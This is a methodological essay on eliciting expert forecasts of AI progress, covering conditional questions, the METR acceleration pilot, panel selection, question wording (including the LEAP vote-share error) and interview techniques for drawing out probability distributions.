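Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI split the problem in a similar way. Cotra estimated how much computing power such a system would need and when a developer could obtain it. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend as the inputs to the second estimate. Willingness to spend is the only one of the three that is mainly about human choices, so an organiser could ask a different expert about it.

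Many AI surveys use a looser condition. Grace and colleagues asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and told respondents to ignore whether it would choose to. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives forecasts that assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible. With such wording, experts don't have to predict whether a developer will choose to go ahead, but they still have to predict all the earlier decisions, because what a laboratory could do in 2035 depends on what investors paid for in the years before.

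Conditional questions are also only a partial remedy because investment and capability affect each other. If spending is still rising in 2032, that is probably because AI has kept improving. One expert may therefore treat the condition as evidence about the technology, while another treats it as an assumption about funding alone. Organisers should say which they mean.

### The METR pilot

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried conditional questions on 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. The two organizations wanted to know whether AI that could do AI research would at least triple the pace of progress.

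METR defined progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year in the two-year period.

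The respondents first answered unconditionally, then answered assuming that tests had shown certain AI abilities by 2027. One of these abilities was doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

| Median probability of threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats humans on month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

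The prospect of AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, made little difference to the experts' or superforecasters' forecasts, because many participants already expected it. The experts thought threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

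METR concludes that the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The medians converge, but almost all of the movement came from the superforecasters. If a person is consistent, their overall probability is the average of their probabilities with and without the condition, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Someone whose probability rises from 8% to 18% when they assume the condition holds can therefore give the condition at most a 44% chance (8 divided by 18). A person who moves only from 20% to 20.5% either already expected the condition to hold or thinks it hardly matters. Group medians need not fit this rule exactly, but it is a good reason to ask participants how likely they think each condition is.

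The two groups disagreed far more about extreme events in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. This fits Morgan's warning about human behaviour, though the groups also interpreted the threefold acceleration differently. Experts generally took it to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with human-like breadth, had arrived, while the superforecasters were split.

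The pilot had only 18 participants, and their answers to several questions differed by factors of a hundred or more, so it is better evidence about how to elicit forecasts than about what will happen. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and METR says that these experts do not represent AI experts in general.

METR has since found that Anthropic improved its models about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That figure comes from a benchmark index at a single company, so it does not answer the pilot's question, which stays open until the end of 2028. The finding still surprised specialists. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt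 had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Covering the schools of thought

An organiser who decides to go ahead needs to list the main positions on the question before choosing experts. On an AI milestone, some serious people extrapolate from measured trends, and some think a crucial idea is still missing. Others believe that benchmarks overstate the abilities of systems that struggle with messy work, or that AI will soon speed up its own development. A panel without a capable advocate of each view would misrepresent the field, however distinguished its members. Grace and colleagues needed thousands of respondents because they wanted to describe a whole profession's opinions. EPA suggests that organisers can run such a survey before or after an elicitation to see how the panel compares with the wider field.

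Morgan's group picked its experts from its own reading of the literature. This works if readers trust the organisers, but on a disputed topic they may suspect a stacked panel. For a trial study of deaths from fine particles in the air, EPA's organisers counted publications to decide who should nominate the experts. In the full study they also took nominations from an outside research institute, which brought in toxicologists and clinical researchers whom the first method had missed. But people tend to nominate colleagues who think as they do, so *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* prefers to find experts through their research or with a grid of the backgrounds the panel needs.

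### How many people

EPA cites an informal survey of 38 elicitations, of which almost 90% used 11 experts or fewer. Small panels can be enough because additional experts help less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that all the experts' errors are equally large on average, and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n experts is then only as accurate as the average of

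n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

| Experts on the panel | Worth, if ρ = 0 | Worth, if ρ = 0.2 | Worth, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same benchmarks, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. On a panel of ten machine-learning researchers, replacing one with someone who reasons differently would help more than adding an eleventh.

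The formula is about the accuracy of an average. A panel meant to show the range of opinion needs enough people to cover every school of thought, preferably two for each in case one drops out or argues the position badly. The health-care guidelines recommend at least five experts, and the literature reviewed for them suggests five to ten. American federal agencies also have an administrative reason to keep panels small, because questioning more than nine outsiders generally requires approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

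### Which kinds of expert

Conditional questions make it easier to mix disciplines, because each person can answer the part they know. Machine-learning researchers can judge capability at a given level of computing power, while economists judge investment and policy specialists judge regulation. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's larger panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. Geography may also matter. In all three of their surveys, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

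Seniority is a poor guide to choosing experts. *Predicting experimental results* tested academics' forecasts of experimental outcomes and found that full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and that heavily cited researchers did no better than others. Fame may be a worse guide, since the experts in Tetlock's study who most overestimated their own accuracy tended to attract the most media attention. Experts also don't need to be skilled in statistics beforehand, because the facilitator can teach them how to express uncertainty.

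### Financial interests and enthusiasts

The EPA wants experts without conflicts of interest. Applied strictly to AI, this rule would exclude most of the people who know what the leading companies are building. Outsiders cannot easily get the same information. Zvi points out that the recent acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and Anthropic removed from its published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

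Insiders can also be too optimistic. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The approach in the health-care guidelines is more workable than excluding people with conflicts of interest. The guidelines recommend keeping conflicts to a minimum, recording those that remain and balancing them with people who hold other views. An organiser can then show the results with and without the company employees.

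Enthusiasm can bias a panel even when no money is involved. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect optimism from people who work on AGI. People who think AGI is close are more likely to enter the field, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. Several early surveys polled attendees at AGI meetings such as the AGI-09 conference. When Grace's group sorted published predictions by profession, 54% of those from AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The samples are small, and the difference does not show which group was right. AGI researchers also have the most relevant knowledge, so leaving them out would be as bad as asking only them.

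Experts also select themselves by deciding whether to reply. In two surveys that used similar questions, 65% of those approached at an AGI conference answered, but only 10% of the members of a Greek association of AI researchers did. Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting named people, following up with reluctant ones and recording who refused.

### Whether to add superforecasters

Superforecasters are practised at giving probabilities and usually have no stake in AI, but they may not know the technical evidence. They were more sceptical than the experts in the pilot, but less so on a technical question in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. Organisers should therefore not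 add superforecasters simply to balance the experts with more cautious forecasts, and should use their track record to judge whether they are more accurate. Organisers should also report the two groups separately, as METR did, because a combined median would have hidden the disagreement between them in the pilot.

### A procedure for an AI milestone

Suppose that an organiser wants to know when AI will be able to run a month-long research project without help. The panel could be chosen like this:

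1. List what the date depends on, and mark each item as technical or as a human decision.
2. Turn the main human decisions into two or three stated conditions, such as different levels of spending on computing.
3. Check that the experts would have a trend, a model or a comparable case to reason from. If they would not, ask them for scenarios instead of probabilities.
4. Write down the schools of thought, and ask a leading member of each whether the list is fair.
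5. Draw a grid with the schools down the side and company, university and independent researchers along the top. Fill it from publications and from nominations by people who disagree with one another.
6. Let someone outside the project choose six to ten names from the grid, with reserves for each school.
7. Record every expert's employer, shareholdings and public predictions, and publish the number of refusals from each school.
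8. Recruit separate groups to judge how likely the conditions are, and add superforecasters as another group if the budget allows.

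## Writing questions that every expert reads the same way

Even a well-chosen panel produces meaningless numbers if its members answer different questions. When one expert expects human-level AI in 2030 and another in 2060, they may disagree about the technology, or the first may be thinking of software that does office work and the second of a robot that can also rewire a house.

### The clarity test

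Decision analysts check for this with the clarity test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the past, present and future could answer it without asking what it means. Morgan's question about the drive to the airport fails as worded, because someone who had watched the whole trip would still have to ask whether to stop timing at the terminal or in the car park.

Even Morgan and Keith's question about climate sensitivity needed a date to be precise. "When will AI reach human level?" needs much more clarification because it leaves at least six things unspecified.

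| Left open | What an expert might assume | One way to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Every task, desk work or only research | Machine-learning research projects that take a person about a month |
| Comparison group | An average worker, a professional or the best person alive | Researchers with at least three years' experience |
| Cost | Any price, or cheaper than a person | No more than a researcher's pay for the same project |
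| Reliability | One success, or success nearly every time | At least 40 projects out of 50 |
| Date | First success in a laboratory, public release or wide use | The day the judges announce the result |
| Judge | The developer, the press or nobody | Three named referees who don't know which reports are the AI's |

The question then becomes: "In what year will the referees first announce that an AI system, working without help and for no more than a researcher's pay, has matched experienced researchers on at least 40 of the 50 projects?" The protocol would list the projects and explain how the referees compare the reports.

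This version still has a weakness, because the date depends on when somebody runs the trial. An expert who thinks AI will be good enough in 2029, but that nobody will test it until 2031, should answer 2031. Organisers can promise a trial every January, or ask when a system would pass if somebody tested it. The second option also passes the clarity test, which requires a definite answer even if nobody will observe it. But organisers who want to score the forecasts later need an answer they can observe.

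Making a question precise also narrows it. Fifty machine-learning projects are a small part of what people mean by "human level", and a system might pass that test while failing at law or plumbing. Several precise questions about different kinds of work are usually better than one broad question that each expert interprets in their own way.

Benchmarks can make a question more precise, but they can also change, so a question about a changing benchmark has to state which set of problems counts. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. LiveCodeBench's makers keep adding new problems, so 80% in one year may be a different achievement from 80% in another.

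### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording on a large scale by giving different versions of their questions to random subsets of respondents. One version asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. In both versions, the researchers told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

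The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. This is odd because, if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the second milestone should come no later than the first.

The gap has appeared in every round of the survey, starting with the first, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported. The latest round took place in December 2024, but its organisers published the results only in September 2026, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents in that round.

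| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the two versions of the question got different answers, and the versions differed in more than their definitions. Only the version about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so respondents to the other version might have allowed for wars or other disasters.

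Fear of disruption is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. The 2023 forecast for tasks reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between those points gives about 30% in 2037. The forecast for occupations was only 10% in 2037. To explain the whole difference, respondents would have to believe in about a two-in-three chance of a disaster serious enough to prevent automation by 2037.

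The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before estimating the date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. A single exception delays a milestone that requires "every" occupation, and these respondents had just thought of one. Nobody prompted the other respondents to think of the hardest task, so many of them may have pictured typical tasks instead. If so, 2047 is closer to a forecast for most tasks than for all of them.

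In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it, then extended that rate into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task than to the 93 years they gave for every occupation. But this projection treats each area separately, and the last area to reach human-level performance could take much longer than the median.

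To find out which explanation is right, organisers would have to change one thing at a time. For example, they could add the same assumption about disruption to the question about occupations for half of its respondents, and leave out the warm-up questions for half of each group. Until someone does this, anyone who quotes 2047 should also quote 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such sensitivity to wording among the limitations of expert surveys.

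### Supplying the years or the probabilities

Organisers have two ways to ask when a milestone will arrive. In a fixed-probability question, they supply probabilities, usually 10%, 50% and 90%, and the expert says how many years it will take to reach each one. In a fixed-year question, they supply years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years from now, and the expert gives the probability that the milestone will arrive by each one. Both formats give three points on a cumulative distribution, and an expert with a settled opinion would describe the same curve in both.

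Grace and colleagues gave each format to a random half of their respondents. For machines that can do every task, the fixed-probability group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the fixed-year group after 34. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether the milestone was more likely than not within 20 years. The published date of 2047 weights the groups equally because nobody knows which format is more accurate.

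Anchoring could push the answers in either direction. A list that runs to 40 or 50 years may suggest that such distant dates are normal. An expert who first names an early year for the 10% chance may stay too close to it when choosing a year for 50%. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards' experiment is a reason to supply the values, since people who did not have to produce their own quantiles were much less overconfident. But that experiment was about the width of the ranges, and the two groups of AI researchers disagreed about where the middle lies.

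The 17-year difference between the formats is larger than the 13-year change in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. The change was still real, since even the fixed-year group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. A repeated survey can therefore measure how opinion changes even when the dates depend on the format, as long as the organisers keep the wording the same.

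Grace and colleagues knowingly kept a mistake in their 2023 survey so that it would stay comparable with earlier rounds. In an early round, someone had used 40 years instead of 50 as the last date in the question about every task.

Changing a question makes its results harder to compare with earlier ones, as a survey at a public event at Harvard shows. Its organisers used the 2023 survey's question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but added the word "unimpeded" and replaced free numerical answers with ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range before the event, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Those differences could explain most of the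 gap, so nobody can tell how much the new wording contributed.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

Format can matter far more when probabilities are small. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when the survey first gave examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The first median is 750,000 times as large as the second.

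The form of the number and the examples changed at the same time, so the result does not show which mattered more. People asked for a percentage may stick to whole numbers, so someone who means "very unlikely" may answer 5. People shown a list of rare accidents may rank extinction among them, whether or not it belongs there.

This is a serious problem for surveys of AI risk, most of which use percentages. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methods of the researcher survey, Katja Grace doubts that the respondents' 5% stands for a tiny probability. Someone who thought the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and they are unlikely to have meant one in a million. Those who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI presumably had more time to correct such a mistake, yet their answers were similar to the other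 respondents' or somewhat higher.

These are good reasons to think that many AI researchers do see a substantial risk. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents put it at 10% or higher, according to Portfolio.hu. The arguments give weaker support to any particular figure, because the answers might change a lot if respondents saw examples. But Grace knew of only one study that had found this effect, and the low answers might be the less reliable ones. An experiment on AI researchers that varied the format and the examples separately would help to settle this.

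An organiser who needs a small probability can show the expert both a percentage and a frequency, such as 0.1% and 1 in 1,000. Any examples in the protocol should cover the whole scale, from a coin toss to a lightning strike. The facilitator can then ask whether the expert really thinks the event is more likely than one example and less likely than the next. Forecasts of AI milestones can also involve small probabilities at early dates, for instance when an expert has to say how likely a breakthrough is within six months.

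### The dispute over a LEAP scenario

The organisers themselves sometimes lose track of what they asked. In the first round of LEAP in 2025, participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Participants then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened.

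The average expert predicted that the rapid scenario would get 23% of the votes. The original version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the first three rounds, presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the discrepancy. The blogger titotal then explained why a share of votes is not a probability in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

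Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p. The expert expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share b to choose it otherwise. The share of votes the expert should expect is

s = pa + (1 − p)b

In titotal's example, the panel has 57 members and p is 23%. The expert thinks 49 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 would choose it if progress were slow. The expected number is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people, which is 37% of the panel. (The post gives 20 people and 35%, a small slip.) An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should therefore answer 37%.

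The best answer also depends on how the institute scores the answers. It penalises the square of the error, which makes the expected share the best answer. If it penalised the size of the error instead, the best answer would be 13 people, or 23%, because the expert thinks slow progress is much more likely. Few people would work this out during a long survey.

The same formula can be run backwards, to find what an answer of 23% would imply about the expert's real opinion.

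| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 23% | Almost 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The report's original wording would be right only in the first row. The two numbers can also agree by luck, when the panellists who wrongly choose "rapid" are expected to balance those who wrongly reject it. The third row uses the figures from titotal's example. An expert who held those views of the panel and answered 23% would be nearly certain that progress would not be rapid.

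A footnote in the report added to the confusion by describing another quantity, the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. titotal reads this as the chance that "rapid" wins the most votes. If an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks "rapid" would win 90% of the time if progress were rapid and 20% of the time if it were not, the chance that "rapid" wins is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

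The institute's researchers had sensible reasons for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Karger also argued that the panel's verdict deserves more trust than a single member's. A member who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. The error barely affected the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence.

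These reasons justify asking the question but not reporting the answers as probabilities, and the institute corrected the text. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal accepts that the other findings stand, but points out that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that many readers would quote this one.

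The correction could not fix the answers. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what participants had to predict. One superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted misreading it, and others probably did too. The 23% may therefore mix forecasts of votes with forecasts of AI.

titotal suggests asking first for the probability of each scenario, then for the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice. A third question would ask what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. The institute could score the second and third answers, and the first would give readers the opinion they want.

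The scenarios also fail the clarity test because each one combines many abilities, and no change to the final question would fix that. In the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Suppose that by 2030 AI outperforms every software engineer but no robot can load a dishwasher. The software ability would fit the rapid scenario while the robots would fall short of the slow one, so even a person who knew everything would have to ask how much weight to give each. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was far too ambitious as a minimum, while some participants thought AI had already reached it.

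Careful wording can also get lost when other people report the results. LEAP asked whether AI would "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of several famous mathematical problems, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the answers as the likelihood of AI "solving" one, which is a stronger claim.

### Trying the questions out

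People who write survey questions can easily miss ambiguities in them because they know what they meant. AI Impacts asked test respondents to say aloud, as they took its survey, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer. This can reveal that someone misread a question even when their answer looks plausible. After such tests, Grace and colleagues suspected that some people took "full automation" to require companies to adopt the machines, although the question explicitly told them to consider only feasibility.

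So an instruction may not be enough, and a facilitator can check whether it has worked by describing a few borderline cases to test respondents. Suppose that in 2031 a laboratory demonstrates a robot surgeon that is better and cheaper than any human, but no hospital buys one. Has surgery become automatable? If two respondents disagree, the question needs another draft, even if they forecast similar dates.

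Misreadings can also show up in the answers. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave lower probabilities for later years, which is impossible because a milestone reached by one year has also been reached by every later year. Others entered a calendar year instead of a number of years. When asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, data or other inputs, suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%. A small pilot would catch many such problems in time to fix them.

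### Asking the same thing twice

Some misunderstandings remain after any pilot, so important quantities are worth covering with more than one question. Grace and colleagues did this for extinction risk. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. A second group estimated the chance that this happens because humans cannot control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the median estimate was 10% for the second event and 5% for the first.

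Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine, much as news reports make botulism seem common. Because the organisers asked both questions, they know that the answer depends on how vividly they describe the danger. If they had asked only the second, they would have published 10% and had no reason to doubt it.

Splitting the sample works with thousands of respondents, but a panel of eight is too small. The facilitator has to ask each expert both versions, preferably an hour or more apart so that the expert does not just repeat the first answer. Grace and colleagues did not ask the same respondent both fixed-year and fixed-probability questions because they feared confusion, but in an interview that confusion is useful. If an expert says a milestone has a 50% chance within 17 years, and later gives it only 30% within 20, the facilitator can show the two answers together and ask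 which one the expert believes.

Before an AI question goes into the final protocol, its organisers can check that:

1. A person who knew every fact could answer without asking what the question means.
2. The wording fixes the task, comparison group, cost, reliability, date and judge.
3. The expert can tell whether to give a date, a probability or a share of people.
4. Questions meant for comparison with each other, or with an earlier survey, share the same assumptions and format.
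5. The years, probabilities and examples on the page do not hint at an answer.
6. Small probabilities appear both as percentages and as odds.
7. Several outsiders have talked through the question aloud and agreed about the borderline cases.
8. A second question approaches the same quantity from another direction, and the facilitator knows what to do if the answers conflict.
9. Someone has already drafted the sentence that will report the result, using the question's own words.

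## Drawing a probability distribution from one expert

Few experts have a ready-made probability distribution, even for a clear question. They build one during the interview, and the order of the steps affects the result. In the climate interviews, the facilitator and the expert completed several tasks before the expert gave any probabilities.

### Before the first number

The facilitator begins by telling the expert why the study is taking place and who will use the answers. According to CCSP, experts nearly always try to give their honest judgement, partly because they know colleagues may ask them to defend it. CCSP also notes that funding, politics or a wish to stay consistent with past public statements can still influence an answer.

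The two then agree on exactly what the expert is estimating, even if the organisers have already tested the wording. From past elicitations, CCSP judged that differences in how experts interpret a question can matter at least as much as the method used to elicit the distribution. In the airport example, Morgan splits the trip into getting to the car, driving, and getting from the car to the gate, and asks only about the drive. He also specifies normal traffic, with no major accidents, ice storms or presidential motorcades.

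Next, the facilitator and the expert go over the evidence, because people tend to rely on whatever comes to mind first. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation in the field to protect. The colleague points out any answer that conflicts with a published result, so the facilitator learns whether the expert had forgotten the result or has a reason to discount it. In a few climate studies, experts had colleagues run new analyses.

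Morgan's group then gives the expert a set of cards, each naming one factor that might affect the quantity. The group prepares the cards with the experts' help before the interviews and includes blank ones so the expert can add, change or combine factors. The expert sorts the cards first by how strongly each factor influences the quantity, then by how much it contributes to uncertainty about the quantity.

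The two orders can be very different. Distance strongly affects how long a drive takes, but a regular driver knows the distance and is uncertain mainly about the traffic. An expert who sorted the cards only once might focus on a powerful but well-understood factor and give too narrow a range. All 14 of Zickfeld and colleagues' experts put clouds first when they ranked factors by contribution to uncertainty.

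### From 45 minutes to 65

The facilitator asks for the extremes first, because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay too close to it. Morgan asks his colleague for the longest time he could expect the drive to take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, and the colleague says it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. When Morgan asks whether it could take even longer in normal traffic, the colleague supposes it could take 65 minutes and raises his maximum to that.

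By the time Morgan asks for the minimum, the colleague expects a challenge and volunteers his reasoning. He says the airport is 30 miles away and the speed limit is 55 miles an hour, but everyone drives at 60, so the trip takes 30 minutes. He sometimes drives a bit faster, so he puts the minimum between 25 and 30 minutes.

Morgan then fills in the middle by naming times and asking for probabilities. The colleague gives a probability of 0.98 for less than 60 minutes and 0.65 for more than 40. The probability of 40 minutes or less is therefore 0.35, and these points complete the cumulative distribution described earlier. Subtracting the cumulative probability at each point from that at the next gives the probability the colleague assigns to the interval between them.

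| Drive time in minutes | Probability | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 40 | 0.35 | 0.023 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.63 | 0.032 |
| 60 to 65 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The facilitator can now check the answers against one another. The probabilities have to add up to 1, and none can be negative, because the cumulative curve can never fall. They should also fit the colleague's experience. If he has made the trip fifty times, a 2% chance of a 60-minute drive implies about one such drive. If he has made it only ten times, Morgan should ask why he considers such a drive so unlikely.

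A straight line between the points at 40 and 60 minutes gives about a 49% chance that the drive will take more than 45 minutes. So the colleague would exceed his first "maximum" on nearly half of his trips, and two follow-up questions were enough to show this.

The interviewer asks for the best estimate last, so that it can't anchor the other answers, and then checks it against the curve. The median of this curve is about 45 minutes, so if the colleague gave 30 as his best estimate, he would probably be thinking of an empty road.

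### Which questions widen the range

Some facilitators try to reduce overconfidence by first giving experts a general-knowledge quiz and showing them how often the truth fell outside their ranges. CCSP reports that such training has little effect, if any. It found that asking how the true value could turn out to be far above the expert's maximum or far below the minimum can help much more. The question probably works better because it prompts the expert to look for a specific reason to change this estimate, such as a missed flight, which a quiz doesn't provide.

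*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* is more favorable to training. It reports some suggestions in the literature that training reduces anchoring and overconfidence, but describes the evidence as weak. Training is worthwhile anyway, because experts who have never given probabilities need explanations and practice questions. The facilitator should still challenge every extreme the expert gives.

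In the usual form of the challenge, as CCSP describes it, the facilitator names a value slightly beyond the expert's limit and asks how it could occur. If the expert can explain it, the facilitator asks whether to move the limit. Some experts find it easier to give a value with a 1-in-100 chance of being exceeded than an absolute maximum. Others give much wider ranges when told to include surprises, even though the original question already covered every possible value. If the range stays too narrow, anyone who uses it to plan research will probably underestimate how much they could learn.

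This technique has its own risk. In slides on forecasting, Morgan warns that adding detail to a story about the future makes it seem more probable and makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine. He prefers to list all the developments that could make a quantity high and all those that could make it low. A facilitator can do something similar by asking for several short explanations of each extreme instead of a single detailed story.

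Researchers have also tried changing the questions. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, then said how confident they were in the range. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, which was still overconfident but much better than in earlier studies. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a method that avoids asking people to estimate values directly. In four experiments, it produced much less overconfidence than eight methods that asked for direct estimates.

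*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) takes the opposite approach to Morgan's. It suggests starting with a guess, putting reasonable limits around it and then deliberately widening them, assuming that a typical person's 50% range contains the true value only 33% of the time. For a bell-shaped distribution, this would mean making the range about 1.6 times as wide. The method is quick, but the right correction differs from person to person, and an expert who has already allowed for overconfidence would end up with too wide a range. It also doesn't draw out reasons for the extremes, as challenging the expert does.

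### When the event may never happen

An AI milestone may never arrive, whereas Morgan's colleague will eventually reach the airport. The cumulative distribution for the milestone's date may therefore level off below 1. An expert who thinks the milestone may never arrive can't answer the question "What is the latest year it could happen?"

The solution is to ask two questions. The facilitator first asks for the probability p that the milestone arrives before some distant date, then asks when it would arrive if it does. If G(t) is the expert's probability that it arrives by year t, assuming that it arrives before the distant date, the overall probability is

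F(t) = p × G(t)

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AGI in this way. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Experts gave the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave the years by which this would be 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened, if it happens. The median probability was 80%, and the median years were 2039, 2050 and 2065. One person with exactly these views would have the following distribution.

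| Year | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2050 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2065 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2100 | 1 | 0.80 |

The overall probability reaches 0.5 halfway between 2050 and 2065, so this person's unconditional median is about 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute's own heading gives the median forecast for AGI as "by 2050" and omits the condition, which makes AGI sound seven years closer. The gap between the conditional and unconditional medians grows as p falls. Someone who gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2100 would have no unconditional median this century, however early their conditional median was.

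The institute took the median of each answer separately, so the two medians may not match any one expert's answers. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 95% chance and a conditional median of 2060, a second gives 80% and 2040, and a third gives 60% and 2050. The medians are 80% and 2050, but none of the three gave both answers. Organisers should therefore work out each expert's overall distribution before combining any answers.

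### An invented interview about an AI milestone

The following interview with a machine-learning researcher is invented. It uses the trial from the previous section, in which an AI system has to match experienced researchers on at least 40 of 50 month-long projects. For this example, the organisers hold the trial every January from 2027 to 2100.

She first sorts the cards by influence and puts computing power at the top. She then sorts them by how uncertain she is about each one, and puts computing power near the bottom because she thinks she can predict its growth fairly well. She is most uncertain about whether models will learn to notice their own mistakes during a long project.

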